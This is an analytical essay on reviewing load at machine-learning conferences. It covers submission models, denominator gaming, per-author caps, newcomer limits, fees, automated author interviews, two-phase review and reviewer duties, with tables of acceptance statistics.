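AI tools let authors write more papers and submit each one with less effort, while the basic model holds both constant. Every author in the model already has one finished paper, so c covers only the submission and the delay. The delay matters little in machine learning, because authors can post a paper on arXiv before a conference accepts it. If an AI agent can also format the paper, answer the reviewers and prepare the next version, c becomes small.

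The table applies the worked case to these changes, with the noise kept at 1 and the additional papers assumed to be as good as the existing ones.

| Papers written | v/c | Submissions with 20 places | Submissions if 37% are accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 55 | 55 |
| 100 | 10 | 74 | 92 |
| 200 | 5 | 62 | 109 |
| 200 | 10 | 94 | 184 |

If a conference accepts a fixed number of papers, doubling the number of papers available to submit raises submissions by only 13%, because authors expect more competition and hold back their weaker work. Making submission easier removes much of that restraint. If the conference instead accepts a fixed percentage of submissions, competition doesn't increase, so twice as many papers lead to twice as many submissions even if submitting is no easier than before. If submitting took no effort, authors would submit everything in either case, and reviewers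 would have to do all the selection.

Unlike a runaway loop, this increase would happen even if reviewers were as accurate as ever. It would also last, because writing a paper is unlikely to take as much effort again. The basic model predicts a return to the old equilibrium after a temporary shock, but a new equilibrium with a heavier load if the effort of writing a paper falls permanently.

In Kuhle's model, authors also choose how many papers to write, and the number is inversely proportional to the cost of writing. If that cost falls by half, the number of papers doubles. Readers still check only as many papers as before, so the share they check falls towards zero as writing gets cheaper. The result depends on the ratio

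readers' total time × cost of writing ÷ time needed to check a paper

If AI reduces the time needed to check a paper faster than the effort needed to write one, the ratio of writing effort to checking time rises and readers can check a larger share of papers. Kuhle's model includes reputations, which anonymous reviewing rules out, but the ratio applies to any review system whose capacity doesn't grow with the number of papers.

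Using AI to produce papers quickly may also make authors worse judges of their own work. Self-screening depends on authors having a reasonable idea of how good their papers are, and someone who received a finished paper from an agent after a few hours may not know which results were fragile, as someone who ran the experiments would. Zhang and colleagues found that the balance between quality and load gets significantly worse when authors are unsure about their papers, though they did not study papers written with AI.

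Both models also take the quality of papers as given. Mu (2024), in *Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review*, lets authors choose how much effort to put into their research. More effort makes a good paper more likely, but it pays off only if reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones. Let p₁ and p₀ be the chances of acceptance for a good paper and a bad one. The share of good papers is then

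1 − (average cost of effort) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)

where the cost is measured against the reward for publication. If the average cost is 0.25 and reviewers accept good papers 80 percentage points more often than bad ones, 69% of papers are good. If noise reduces that difference to 50 points, only 50% are. Bergstrom and Gross name the fixed quality of papers as perhaps their most important simplification. Mu's result suggests that it makes them too optimistic, because noisy reviewing would then encourage authors to submit more of their weak papers and also to write weaker ones. Mu's authors always submit, however, and no study has combined the two effects or estimated either of them for machine learning.

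## Submitting weak papers to raise the acceptance of others

In their ICML 2026 position paper, Shan and colleagues describe how someone could submit weak papers, expecting all of them to be rejected, so that the conference accepts more of that person's other papers. They call this denominator gaming, because the total number of submissions is the denominator of the acceptance rate. The motive differs from the one in the Bergstrom–Gross model, where authors submit a weak paper because a journal might accept it. Denominator gaming would work only at a conference that accepts a steady share of submissions and rejects nearly all the weak papers.

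### The arithmetic

Let Nh be the number of ordinary papers, Na the number of weak ones and α the share of all submissions that the conference accepts. If the conference rejects every weak paper, ordinary papers fill all α × (Nh + Na) places, and their acceptance rate is

α × (Nh + Na) ÷ Nh = α × (1 + Na ÷ Nh)

A conference that accepts 25% of submissions will accept 2,500 of 10,000 ordinary papers. If 2,000 weak papers are also submitted and all of them are rejected, the conference will accept 3,000 ordinary papers, raising their acceptance rate to 30%. The conference still reports a rate of 25%, but a sixth of the accepted papers would have been rejected without the weak submissions.

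Reviewers will accept some share q of the weak papers, which makes the ordinary papers' acceptance rate α + (α − q) × Na ÷ Nh. For heavily AI-written papers, q seems to be small. About 9% of ICLR 2026 submissions had more than 50% AI text, and NeurIPS cites a check with Pangram's detector that classed only 1% of ICLR's accepted papers as AI-generated. If the two figures are comparable, ICLR accepted about 3% of such papers. With q at 3%, the ordinary papers' rate in the example would be 29.4% instead of 30%.

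The extra places go mostly to papers near the acceptance line. The table's estimates of this effect are based on the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, in which differences between papers accounted for 55% of the variation in committees' average scores. The estimates assume that scores follow a bell curve and that the conference accepts the top 30% of ordinary papers instead of the top 25%.

| Quality among ordinary papers | Chance of acceptance without weak papers | Chance with 2,000 weak papers |
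|---|---|---|
| Better than 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Better than 90% | 66% | 74% |
| Better than 75% | 40% | 49% |
| Better than 50% | 16% | 22% |
| Better than 10% | 1% | 1% |

### Everyone else gains too

The 500 extra acceptances in the example are spread over all 10,000 ordinary papers. Someone who wrote five of those papers would gain 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 acceptances on average by submitting 2,000 weak papers. Even if all five papers were better than 75% of the others, the gain would be only 0.44. The gain also shrinks as conferences grow. ICML (2026) reports 24,661 submissions, and at that size the author of five typical papers would gain about 0.1 acceptances from the same 2,000 weak papers.

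Submitting the 2,000 papers in the hope of acceptance would get far more papers accepted: 20, if reviewers accepted 1% of them. Submitting them to help other papers is the better strategy only if each weak paper has less than a one-in-8,000 chance of acceptance, or if the person does not want their name on such papers.

A large laboratory would have more to gain. The most prolific author at ICLR 2025 was on 42 papers, and in the example about two more of them would be accepted.

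Shan and colleagues accept that other authors would benefit, but reply that someone gaming the system could concentrate on one topic so that fewer people share the gain. That works only if the conference holds its acceptance rate steady within each topic, and they give no evidence that any conference does. A sudden pile of weak papers on one topic would also reach the same few area chairs, who would be more likely to notice it.

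They add that people who manipulate shared figures often don't mind if others benefit, and compare researchers who submit weak papers to raise acceptance to ticket resellers who use bots and people who inflate follower counts on social media. The comparison is weak because those manipulators keep much of the benefit, while a researcher with five papers out of 10,000 would get 0.05% of the benefit from the weak submissions.

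### How steady acceptance rates are

Shan and colleagues calculated acceptance rates at 25 conferences from 2021 to 2025. The table covers six of those conferences. The standard deviation, in percentage points, measures how far the rate in a typical year was from the mean.

| Conference | Mean acceptance rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 25.5% | 0.5 |
| ICML | 25.2% | 2.8 |
| ICLR | 31.2% | 1.3 |
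| ACL | 21.2% | 0.6 |
| CVPR (computer vision) | 24.1% | 1.3 |
| AAAI | 20.6% | 3.2 |

Five of the 25 conferences had a standard deviation below 1, and six had one above 2. NeurIPS and ACL therefore fit the premise well, but ICML and AAAI do not. The computer-vision conference ECCV had the lowest standard deviation, but it meets every other year, so its figure comes from only two rates.

Even the NeurIPS figure depends on the choice of years. According to Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*, a compilation of conference data, NeurIPS accepted between 20% and 21% of submissions from 2017 to 2020 and between 25.6% and 26.1% from 2021 to 2024. The standard deviation of the acceptance rate from 2017 to 2025 is about 2.4 percentage points instead of 0.5. The jump came in 2021, when NeurIPS received slightly fewer papers than the year before and accepted 435 more. Extra room at the venue can't explain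 it, because the 2020 and 2021 conferences were both online.

Since then, the rate has barely changed while submissions have more than tripled. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, count 7,896 papers accepted to the main track.

| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 9,467 | 1,899 | 20.1% |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 9,122 | 2,334 | 25.6% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 15,671 | 4,035 | 25.7% |
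| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 30,709 | 7,896 | 25.7% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |

The 2026 rate for NeurIPS rests on the second-hand count of 30,709. With the other reported figure, 40,000, it would be about 20%.

### A target or a stable standard

A steady acceptance rate may mean that the chairs aim for it, or that they apply the same standard every year to submissions of similar quality. Submitting weak papers helps others get accepted only if the chairs aim for the rate. A conference with a fixed standard that received 2,000 weak papers on top of its usual 10,000 would still accept 2,500, and its rate would fall to 20.8%.

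The NeurIPS program chairs say they judged papers against a standard in 2025. They settled borderline papers by agreement between area chairs and senior area chairs, stayed comfortably below the venue's capacity, and concluded that space "played a negligible role compared to scientific merit". But they also cite the acceptance rate, "on par with that of previous years", as evidence that their decisions matched earlier standards. That argument holds only if the submissions were as good as before, and it suggests the chairs would have treated an unusual rate as a warning sign.

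Some participants describe the process differently. *NeurIPS 2025 Area Chair Experience* (2025), an area chair's account, quotes a message saying that senior area chairs had ranked the papers. The area chair concludes that there were too many submissions, so the senior area chairs had to reject some papers that area chairs had recommended. A post on the forum CSPaper relays an anonymous senior area chair's claim that NeurIPS rejected about 400 approved papers for lack of space. Nobody has confirmed that number. Accepting 400 more papers would have made the acceptance rate 26.4%, also close to previous years' rates, so the claim doesn't settle whether the chairs had a target rate.

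ICLR's scores offer some evidence that it has a target acceptance rate. Shan and colleagues report that the average rating of its submissions fell from 5.44 in 2023 to 5.14 in 2025, and the average for accepted papers fell from 6.59 to 6.43. Its acceptance rate stayed close to 31%, so ICLR seems to have accepted some papers with scores that would have been too low two years earlier. However, the scores may have fallen because reviewers became stricter, not because the papers were worse.

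ICLR let its acceptance rate fall from 32% to 27% in 2026. It accepted about 21 more papers for every 100 extra submissions, whereas a fixed target of 32% would have required 32. NeurIPS 2026 looks more like a conference with a target, because its submissions rose by 42% in a year and its acceptance rate did not fall. Its submissions may have been as good as the previous year's, but the spread of AI-written text in its other tracks makes that hard to assume.

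Chairs can set an acceptance rate by policy. NeurIPS (2025) accepted 40 of 496 candidates (8%) in its first position-paper track and attributed the low rate partly to its strategy for trying out the track.

Shan and colleagues attribute steady acceptance rates to prestige, since a low rate signals that a conference is selective. Prestige would explain why chairs don't let the rate rise, but not why they would accept extra papers to stop it from falling. A conference that kept accepting 2,500 papers as submissions surged would look more selective. Chairs may still prefer a steady rate because it is an easy guideline to give 200 senior area chairs, or because authors complain when it drops.

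### No known case

Nobody has reported a real case of denominator gaming. Shan and colleagues say their work shows that it is feasible and harmful, not that it is inevitable.

They do present what they call emerging signs of it. They ran an AI-text detector on abstracts from NeurIPS and ICLR and found that average scores had risen sharply since 2022, especially among papers that were not accepted. At ICLR 2026, accepted papers averaged 0.38 and the others 0.44. The scores suggest that more authors use AI to write, but they don't show why anyone submitted a paper. Comparing accepted and rejected papers is also shaky for NeurIPS, because few of its rejected papers are public. Paper Copilot lists 251 of them for 2025, out of more than 16,000 submissions that were not accepted.

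The closest thing to an actual flood is in natural language processing. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) states that 38% of the roughly 17,000 submissions in May 2026 came from authors with no available publication record. It also mentions "cases of outright spam" but does not give their number or a motive. Most of the authors in the 38% submitted only one paper, which fits newcomers better than an organised scheme, although someone using many false names would produce the same pattern.

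Proving that someone submitted weak papers to help others get accepted would be difficult, because those papers would look like any other weak papers. Investigators would have to connect the people who submitted them to the people whose papers benefited.

### Floods without any intent

Weak papers from honest authors add just as much to the reviewing load, and they have the same effect on the acceptance line, because the formula depends only on the numbers of papers.

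The ACL Rolling Review figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose that one conference decided on all 17,000 papers and accepted 21.5% of them, the average that Shan and colleagues give for EMNLP. Suppose also that it accepted papers by authors without a publication record half as often as the others, roughly the gap that ICLR found between papers with and without a reviewer among their authors. The other authors would then have an acceptance rate of about 26.5%, five percentage points above the average. This is the same gain as in the gaming example, although almost everyone may have submitted in good faith.

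A flood of weak submissions would therefore raise established authors' acceptance rate at a conference with a target rate, even if their papers were no better. Their reviewing load would also grow, and the conference would accept weaker papers on average.

### Committing to a number of acceptances

Shan and colleagues propose that conferences commit in advance to accepting a number of papers within a set range, however many are submitted. In the worked example, a range of 2,400 to 2,600 would keep the acceptance rate for ordinary papers between 24% and 26% regardless of how many weak papers arrived, provided that reviewers rejected the weak ones.

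They raise the main objection themselves. A conference would have to choose and justify the range, and it would have to reject good papers in a year with unusually strong submissions. They also expect resistance because the field is used to judging conferences by their acceptance rates.

Rapid growth makes this objection stronger. If NeurIPS had limited its 2026 acceptances to the 2025 number, it would have accepted about 17% of 30,709 submissions and rejected some 2,600 papers that it actually accepted. Many of those would have gone to another conference and needed new reviews. Raising the range each year in line with the previous year's submissions would avoid this, but weak papers submitted one year would then raise everyone's chances the next.

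NeurIPS already limits one part of its programme in this way. The number of workshops (small meetings that researchers propose and organise) it could accept for 2026 depended partly on the number of rooms in three cities. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 477 proposals, and the organisers wrote that they wished they could have accepted many more. Acceptance rates were 21.5% in Sydney, 25.4% in Paris and 23.6% in Atlanta, so a rate near a quarter can also arise where rooms limit the number accepted.

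Accepting a fixed number of papers has an advantage even if nobody tries to game the conference, because authors hold back more of their weak papers when places are limited, as in the Bergstrom–Gross model.

A conference could also let the range grow with its supply of qualified reviewers, which is harder to inflate than the number of submissions. ACL Rolling Review has adopted a related rule. From October 2026, it reviews only as many submissions as its reviewers can handle, but the rule doesn't limit how many papers conferences accept.

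## Limits on submissions and early rejection

Caps on submissions spread across AI conferences in 2026, but the caps in force so far probably remove only a few per cent of the reviewing. Rejecting papers after a quicker look saves much more of it, but has drawbacks for authors.

### Caps on papers per author

ICLR limits each author to 20 submissions for 2027. CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, introduced a limit of 25 for 2025 and has kept it. ACL Rolling Review now allows each author 20 submissions per cycle, at most five of them as first author. The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) announced annual quotas per author in June 2026.

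ICLR's program chairs want the cap to stop people from flooding the conference with AI-generated papers and from using co-authorship to get around a separate limit on newcomers. They don't consider 20 papers reasonable and find it hard to imagine one person contributing meaningfully to so many. They chose a lenient limit because a stricter rule at short notice might have put students at risk, since students often can't control which papers their supervisor expects to be on.

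Fewer than 0.2% of ICLR's authors submitted more than 20 papers the year before. Many of them had acceptance rates well below average, and none had more than 20 papers accepted. The share of papers above the limit could still be larger than 0.2%. If ICLR 2026 had 50,000 authors (an assumed figure) and 100 of them (0.2%) were each ten papers over the limit, the excess would be up to 1,000 papers, or 5% of submissions.

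But the cap only limits how many papers can carry one person's name, so the total number of submissions need not fall. A professor with 30 papers can take their name off ten of them, and the students can still submit all 30. That may make authorship more honest, but it doesn't reduce the reviewing load.

Submission limits can hurt co-authors. ICLR warns authors who register too many papers, and if they are still over the limit at the full-paper deadline, it rejects excess papers at random until everyone is within it. A student's only paper can be rejected because a co-author submitted too many. Random rejection can also remove more papers than necessary. Suppose two professors each have 21 papers, one over the limit, and share one of them. Rejecting the shared paper would bring both within the limit, but a random draw will probably pick a different one, and ICLR then has to reject a second.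 CVPR's 2025 rule was more predictable, because the chairs rejected any papers an author registered after the first 25.

arXiv's cap of two submissions a month, which Lemire (2026) discusses in *Research paper overload*, is an early sign of how little a generous cap does. The site's total still rose by about 4% in the month the cap began.

### One paper per newcomer

ICLR also allows each author at most one paper on which no author is qualified to review. To qualify, an author needs at least one accepted paper at a listed conference or journal. CVPR adopted the same limit for 2027, but its list omits the main language-processing conferences, which ICLR includes, and adds the graphics conference SIGGRAPH. A language researcher who has published only at ACL therefore doesn't qualify at CVPR, and a graphics researcher may not qualify at ICLR. CVPR counts only the papers in an author's OpenReview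 profile, so an author whose profile omits their qualifying papers doesn't qualify either.

At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no reviewer among their authors, and about 40% of those came from authors with more than one such paper. The rule could therefore have affected at most 8% of submissions, and it would have removed 4% if those authors had two papers each. It would have saved an even smaller share of reviews, because the chairs desk-rejected a quarter of the no-reviewer papers anyway. The chairs expected many more such papers for 2027, which would make the rule more effective.

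ACL Rolling Review considered letting each newcomer submit one paper without supplying a reviewer, but decided against it. In its May cycle, 38% of submissions supplied no reviewer, and most of their authors had submitted only one paper, so the allowance would have let nearly all of these submissions in. Its new policy instead limits the number of papers reviewed to what its reviewers can handle. For each submission, authors can name a qualified person who will review or serve as a chair, and one person can support at most two submissions. Papers without such a person enter a lottery for the remaining capacity, and ACL Rolling Review desk-rejects those not selected.

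How many newcomers get in depends on how much extra work the established reviewers do. ACL Rolling Review sets a maximum of ten reviews for someone who supports two papers, or five per paper. If 62% of submissions each bring five reviews, that averages 3.1 per submission, just enough to give every paper three. If supporters do only three reviews per paper, no reviews are left for the lottery. The lottery also gives excellent papers and spam the same chance.

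Any rule of this kind gives newcomers a reason to look for a qualified co-author. ICLR's chairs admit that theirs creates an incentive for "gift authorships", in which a qualified researcher joins a paper without contributing to it, and say they are watching for such deals. The cap of 20 papers limits the damage, but someone who put their name on 20 newcomers' papers would have to write six reviews, while the papers would need 60 at three each. ACL Rolling Review has reduced the temptation by letting non-authors support a paper, provided they vouch that it is ready for a top conference. It can penalise or ban accounts that systematically endorse poor work.

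ICLR's chairs say the new rules also disadvantage some established researchers who have published only in venues missing from the list, and some junior researchers who have several good papers waiting after poor reviews elsewhere. They believe that keeping the old rules would have placed a heavier burden on most authors.

### The critics' simulation

In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov and colleagues argue that such limits save little work and put most of the burden on new authors. They simulated a conference where three reviewers read each paper, and set the noise in the reviews to match the NeurIPS consistency experiments. The simulated authors differed in ability, which partly predicted the quality of their papers. The simulation ran for three cycles so that some authors would have a past acceptance, and the conference always accepted the same number of papers.

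| Rule | Papers submitted | Reviewing hours saved | Share of the best 3% of papers accepted | Blocked papers led by the newest authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | n/a | 91% | n/a |
| ICLR's newcomer rule | 96.4% | about 4% | 89% | 76% |
| Every paper needs an author with a past acceptance | 90.2% | 10% | 84% | 68% |
| Each lead author submits their best two papers | 75.6% | 24% | 89% | 29% |

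The 4% for ICLR's rule agrees with the estimate from the conference's own figures. The newest authors made up about 29% of the simulated authors but led 76% of the papers that the rule blocked. A past acceptance was a poor sign of ability, because many acceptances were due to luck in noisy reviewing. Authors with one were only about a tenth of a standard deviation better than the rest, so the blocked papers were about as good as the others.

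That last finding assumes, in the critics' favour, that newcomers have the same range of ability as everybody else and that nobody submits a careless paper. The real ICLR accepted no-reviewer papers at about half the usual rate, so the rule probably blocks worse papers than the simulation suggests. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out low-effort submissions. A limit may also deter someone who would otherwise have submitted 50 AI-written papers, which a simulation with a fixed supply of papers can't capture.

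The limit of two papers per lead author is stricter than any current rule. Under it, about 6% of the best papers never reached a reviewer, because some authors had more than two of them. The conference still accepted nearly as many of the best papers as before, since fewer papers competed for the same places. This result depends on authors judging their own work with less than half the error variance of a reviewer. Large groups could get around the limit, since a professor with 15 students can have each of them lead two papers.

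### The ICLR 2027 cycle so far

ICLR received about 42,600 papers for 2027, more than twice as many as the year before, despite both limits. It desk-rejected 1,682 of them, or about 4%, the same share as in the 2026 cycle. Even if all of those rejections were made to enforce a quota, the quotas directly removed no more than 4% of submissions.

Authors may have dropped some of the 60,000 submissions reported around the deadline after ICLR warned them, but the conference has not published a breakdown. Hiemstra responded to that figure with a more radical proposal, that conferences should have invited speakers only, which could also improve the representation of women and of researchers from low-income countries. This would end the reviewing, but newcomers unknown to the organisers would need another way to get noticed.

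ICLR plans to announce its decisions on 16 December 2026, so nobody can yet compare newcomers' acceptance rates before and after the rule. The chairs say they will share outcome data with other conferences. The most useful figures would be the number of papers over each quota at the abstract deadline and the share of submissions that still had no reviewer.

### Fees and interviews

A conference can also charge for submissions, as the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) began doing for 2026. In the Bergstrom and Gross model, doubling the cost of submitting reverses the effect of doubling the reward, so the share of authors who submit falls from 74% to 55% and the reviewing load falls by a quarter. A fee would have to be large to double the cost, since it would have to equal the total existing cost to an author, including the delay.

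Bergstrom and Gross doubt that fees are a good solution. Fees favour authors whose institutions can pay, and making submission laborious instead delays the publication of research. Bergstrom and Gross also conjecture that a fee would drive the strongest authors to competing journals, leaving the journal that charges with weaker papers. For example, if an acceptance is worth $10,000 to an author and one of two similar journals starts charging $200, some authors leave and competition there becomes easier. An author with a middling paper might see the chance of acceptance rise from 20% to 25%, which is worth $500 and more than covers the fee. An author with an excellent paper might go from 90% to 91%, which is worth only $100, and would do better to submit elsewhere.

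Nobody has tested this conjecture, and it may not apply well to machine-learning conferences because it assumes that fewer submissions improve the remaining authors' chances. If a conference accepts a steady share of its submissions, a fee that keeps weak papers away also reduces the number of places, so the remaining authors' chances get worse. Strong and middling authors would then both have a reason to submit to a free conference. Either way, a conference that charges while its rivals don't will probably lose good papers.

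TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) announces that, from January 2027, some papers will go to full review only after their authors take an automated interview, which will be harder for authors who don't know their work well. In September 2026, TMLR published one editor-in-chief's account of talking to authors about ten papers that the journal was about to desk-reject. Most of them could not answer basic or technical questions about their work. The automated interview's questions follow principles from educational testing, and the journal cites an experiment that evaluated them with human participants.

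An interview takes an honest author a little time, but someone who has barely read their AI-written paper will find it hard to pass, so it targets careless submissions better than a fee does. Its effect on reviewers' workload is unknown. The editors already meant to reject the ten papers in September, so those papers can't show how common careless authors are. Some careful authors may do badly in an automated interview, perhaps because they are nervous or not fluent in English, while other authors may prepare for it with the same AI that wrote the paper.

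TMLR will also raise its standard. It used to ask that a paper go beyond a typical class project, and it will now count as a class project anything that a few generic prompts to an AI agent can produce. ICLR makes a softer appeal to first-time submitters, reminding them that rejected and withdrawn papers stay online under their names and asking anyone who isn't certain that everything in their paper is correct to keep working on it.

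### Desk rejection when venues share reviewers

Bergstrom and Gross also add desk rejection to their model of a single elite journal. The editor forms a rough impression of each paper, D, equal to its quality plus an error with standard deviation σD, and sends the paper to reviewers only if D is above a threshold. The journal then accepts or rejects the reviewed papers based only on the reviewers' scores. The editor sets the threshold to maximize the average quality of accepted papers.

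Everyone gained in the cases they calculated. Reviewers had fewer papers to read, the journal published better ones, and fewer authors submitted papers only to have them rejected. The gains were larger when the editor's error was about the same size as the reviewers' (σD = 1) than when it was twice as large (σD = 2). The model leaves out the editor's time. A journal editor can probably spare it, but conference chairs would have to spend thousands of hours screening 25,000 papers.

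Early rejection helps less when several venues use the same reviewers. Suppose a review takes three hours and three conferences share the reviewers equally. Each conference bears only about one hour of the resulting fatigue but gets the full benefit of the review, so it will request a review that is worth two hours to it, even though the field as a whole loses. Bergstrom and Gross call this a "tragedy of the reviewer commons" and conclude that competing journals will desk-reject fewer papers than would be best for everyone.

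Machine-learning conferences fit this description well, since roughly half or more of the reviewers listed by one major conference in 2023 and 2024 were also listed by another. A desk-rejection rate of 4% at a conference that rejects or loses nearly three-quarters of its papers is consistent with too little early rejection, but there are other explanations, such as the time that screening takes and the chairs' fear of rejecting a good paper unread. For 2027, CVPR has widened its grounds for desk rejection, which now include fabricated content, hidden instructions to AI tools, and papers that reviewers cannot meaningfully assess, as well as violations of the format rules and quotas.

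### Two-phase review at AAAI

In two-phase review, every paper gets a few reviews, and the conference rejects the weakest before assigning more reviewers to the rest. AAAI used this system for 2026. According to a post on the forum CSPaper, it rejected about 13,000 of 29,000 submissions (45%) after the first phase. The share reached 67% in the busiest areas. Computer vision alone had about 10,000 papers.

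If each paper gets two reviews in the first phase and each survivor gets two more, AAAI would need 90,000 reviews, compared with 116,000 if every paper got four. At three hours per review, this would save 78,000 hours, or 22%.

Two careless reviews could get a good paper rejected early. The table estimates how often this happens, based on the review noise measured at NeurIPS in 2014 and assuming that the conference accepts a quarter of its submissions in every case.

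| Reviewing scheme | Average reviews per paper | Chance of acceptance for a paper better than 90% of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Four reviews for every paper | 4.0 | 71% |
| Two reviews, reject 45%, then two more | 3.1 | 70% |
| Two reviews, reject 67%, then two more | 2.7 | 66% |
| Three reviews for every paper | 3.0 | 66% |

Rejecting 45% of papers after two reviews hardly hurts strong papers, because a paper that does badly with two reviewers seldom recovers enough with two more. Rejecting 67% lowers strong papers' chance of acceptance by about five percentage points. That leaves them no worse off than if every paper had three reviews, as at ICLR 2027, and takes about a tenth less work. Conferences that need to save reviews should therefore prefer two phases to giving every paper fewer reviews. These estimates assume that first-phase reviewers are as accurate as the others, and that nobody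 gives a paper a low score just to avoid more work on it.

Authors whose papers AAAI rejects early get fewer comments, but they hear back sooner and can submit elsewhere, which moves some of the reviewing load to the next conference. According to the CSPaper post, many of the 13,000 papers were likely to go to ICLR 2026. Even at the lowest resubmission estimate, 24%, they would have made up about 16% of ICLR's submissions.

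### The staged funnel

Arbuzov and colleagues propose to go much further and reserve full reviews for fewer than a third of papers. The table shows how their design would handle 1,000 submissions.

| Stage | Who judges | Papers in | Papers out | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the full paper | AI | 1,000 | 800 | 0 |
| Ranking of short summaries | Authors of other submissions | 800 | 300 | 1,600 |
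| Three full reviews each | Authors of other submissions | 300 | 245 | 1,800 |

The AI check screens for unclear writing and basic errors of reasoning, not for the merit of the idea. AI then drafts a short summary of each paper that passes, giving the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the evidence. The authors correct and approve the summary. Each reader ranks ten randomly assigned summaries, which should take about an hour. Twenty readers rank each paper's summary, and the top 300 papers go to full review, where three people check whether the paper supports the claims in its summary. The final ranking combines the summary rankings with the reviews.

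One author of each submission serves as a reader and needs no previous publications. The number of readers therefore grows with the number of papers, and newcomers can submit on the same terms as everyone else. ACL Rolling Review also ties reviewing capacity to submissions, but counts only qualified people.

The design would take 3,400 hours of reviewing, a little over half of the 6,000 needed today for three two-hour reviews of every paper. At the size of NeurIPS 2026, it would save about 80,000 hours. Authors would also need half an hour to correct each of the 800 summaries, which would raise the total from 3,400 to 3,800 hours. In the simulation, the funnel accepted 95.5% of papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% under today's system. If the conference repeated the process with new readers, it would accept 73% of the papers it had accepted the first time, compared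 with about half today.

These gains depend on three quantities that nobody has measured. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that placing a summary in a set of ten is as accurate as one full review, that authors drawn from the submissions judge as well as today's reviewers, and that the AI check is as reliable as one full review. The first assumption looks optimistic, since a reader would spend about six minutes on a summary and two hours on a review. Even so, when they made the rankings of summaries three times as noisy, the funnel still accepted 85.8% of those strong papers. It fell to today's level only when every judgment by an author was about six times as noisy as a review is now. A poor AI check would do more harm to the very best papers. With eight times the assumed noise in that check, the funnel accepted 93.4% of the top 0.5%, compared with 98% today.

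The simulation also leaves out cheating. Readers with competing papers gain by ranking rivals low, and authors may exaggerate in their summaries. Organisers could have people rank only papers from outside their own group, which would remove the incentive to mark down rivals but make the rankings somewhat less accurate. The full reviews should catch many exaggerated claims. The closest precedent is the ALMA telescope, whose applicants rank one another's proposals in sets of ten. But those proposals are already short, whereas the value of a machine-learning paper often depends on a proof or an experiment that a summary can only mention. A conference could test the first assumption with little extra work by running the summary rankings alongside its normal reviews for one year and comparing the results.

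These savings would reduce the feedback authors get. Of every 1,000 papers, 700 would get no written review from a person. A paper that fails the AI check gets the AI's report, and one rejected at the ranking stage also gets its average place in the sets of ten. An average place of eighth out of ten, based on twenty readers, probably gives authors a better idea of their chances elsewhere than three noisy reviews do, and might persuade some of them not to resubmit. The ranking doesn't explain what is wrong with the paper, and that explanation matters most to students and others who have no experienced colleague to ask.

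## Duties, rewards and AI help for reviewers

Caps and early rejection reduce the number of reviews a conference needs. Conferences have also tried to get more or better reviewing from the same community through duties, penalties, rewards and AI tools. Several of these measures only move the work from one group to another, and none of the trials so far appears to have measured fatigue.

### Who owes reviews at ICLR

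For 2027, ICLR requires at least six reviews from every author on three or more papers, and at least three from one qualified author of any other paper. In *Governance Outruns Analysis*, Xing and Brian (2026) applied these rules to the 19,814 submissions to ICLR 2026. Submitting authors would have had to write 63,879 reviews, or 84% of the 75,859 that ICLR collected.

That comes to about 3.2 reviews per submission. The duty is just large enough to give each paper three reviews, roughly the number that papers received in the 2027 cycle, but too small for four. The rule probably supplied fewer than that in 2027, because ICLR expected more submissions without a qualified author.

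Only 19% of the authors, about 12,000 people, would have owed any reviews. The 9,268 people with three or more papers would have had to do most of the work. An average submission had 5.7 authors and received 3.8 reviews, so Xing and Brian count each author as using 0.67 reviews per paper. The table compares this share with the number of reviews required under the rule.

| Papers the author is on | Reviews the author uses | Reviews the author owes | Owed ÷ used |
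|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (signed up as its reviewer) | 0.7 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 6.1 | 6 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 13.5 | 6 | 0.4 |

The few people with more than nine papers review less than their share, but they account for less than 7% of the shortfall. Most of it comes from the many co-authors who are not required to review.

Xing and Brian propose that every qualified author owe about 0.87 reviews per paper. Someone with three papers would owe two or three reviews, and someone with 20 would owe 17 or 18. About 42,000 people would share the work, which should help anyone who now gets six papers at ICLR and as many again at the next conference. But the total number of reviews would stay the same, and area chairs would have to supervise more than three times as many people, many of whom would review only one paper.

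The 2027 rule probably brings in some new reviewers. In 2026, 20% of submissions had no author on the program committee, but at most about 9% had no qualified author. More than half of that 20% therefore had an author who could have served. If each of those papers, about 2,200, now brings three reviews, ICLR gains up to 6,600 reviews.

Xing and Brian also calculated that a team of newcomers has an incentive to offer a qualified researcher a gift authorship as long as the lead author keeps more than a twentieth of the credit for each paper.

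### Penalties for failing to review

In 2025, NeurIPS began withholding reviews from authors who had not delivered their own reviews on time. This penalty is fairly mild, since it mainly leaves a late reviewer less time to prepare a reply. For gross negligence, the chairs rejected papers that the reviewer had co-authored, and they reversed decisions in 11 such cases. They did not report how often they withheld reviews, or whether fewer reviewers were late as a result.

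Eleven cases among 21,575 submissions is very few. According to Zhong, CVPR rejected 19 papers in 2025 that it would otherwise have accepted, mostly because an author had abandoned their reviewing duties. Zhong believes the numbers are low because chairs punish only the clearest cases, rather than because very few people neglect their reviews this badly. Rejecting a paper is such a severe penalty that chairs need indisputable evidence, such as a missing review rather than a vague one that asks for "more experiments".

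These penalties also affect people who did nothing wrong. ICLR may reject every paper by an author who had to review and did not finish. If an author on five papers has a 2% chance of not finishing, the expected loss is 0.1 papers, the same as if each paper depended on a different reviewer with a 2% chance. But all five papers could be rejected together, so one person's lapse can harm five teams. Xing and Brian found 899 submissions in the 2026 cycle whose only qualified author was on at least three papers. Their co-authors can't see whether that person is doing the reviews, and ICLR doesn't let them add anyone after the abstract deadline. Xing and Brian would replace rejection with a debt that reduces the reviewer's own submission limit the following year.

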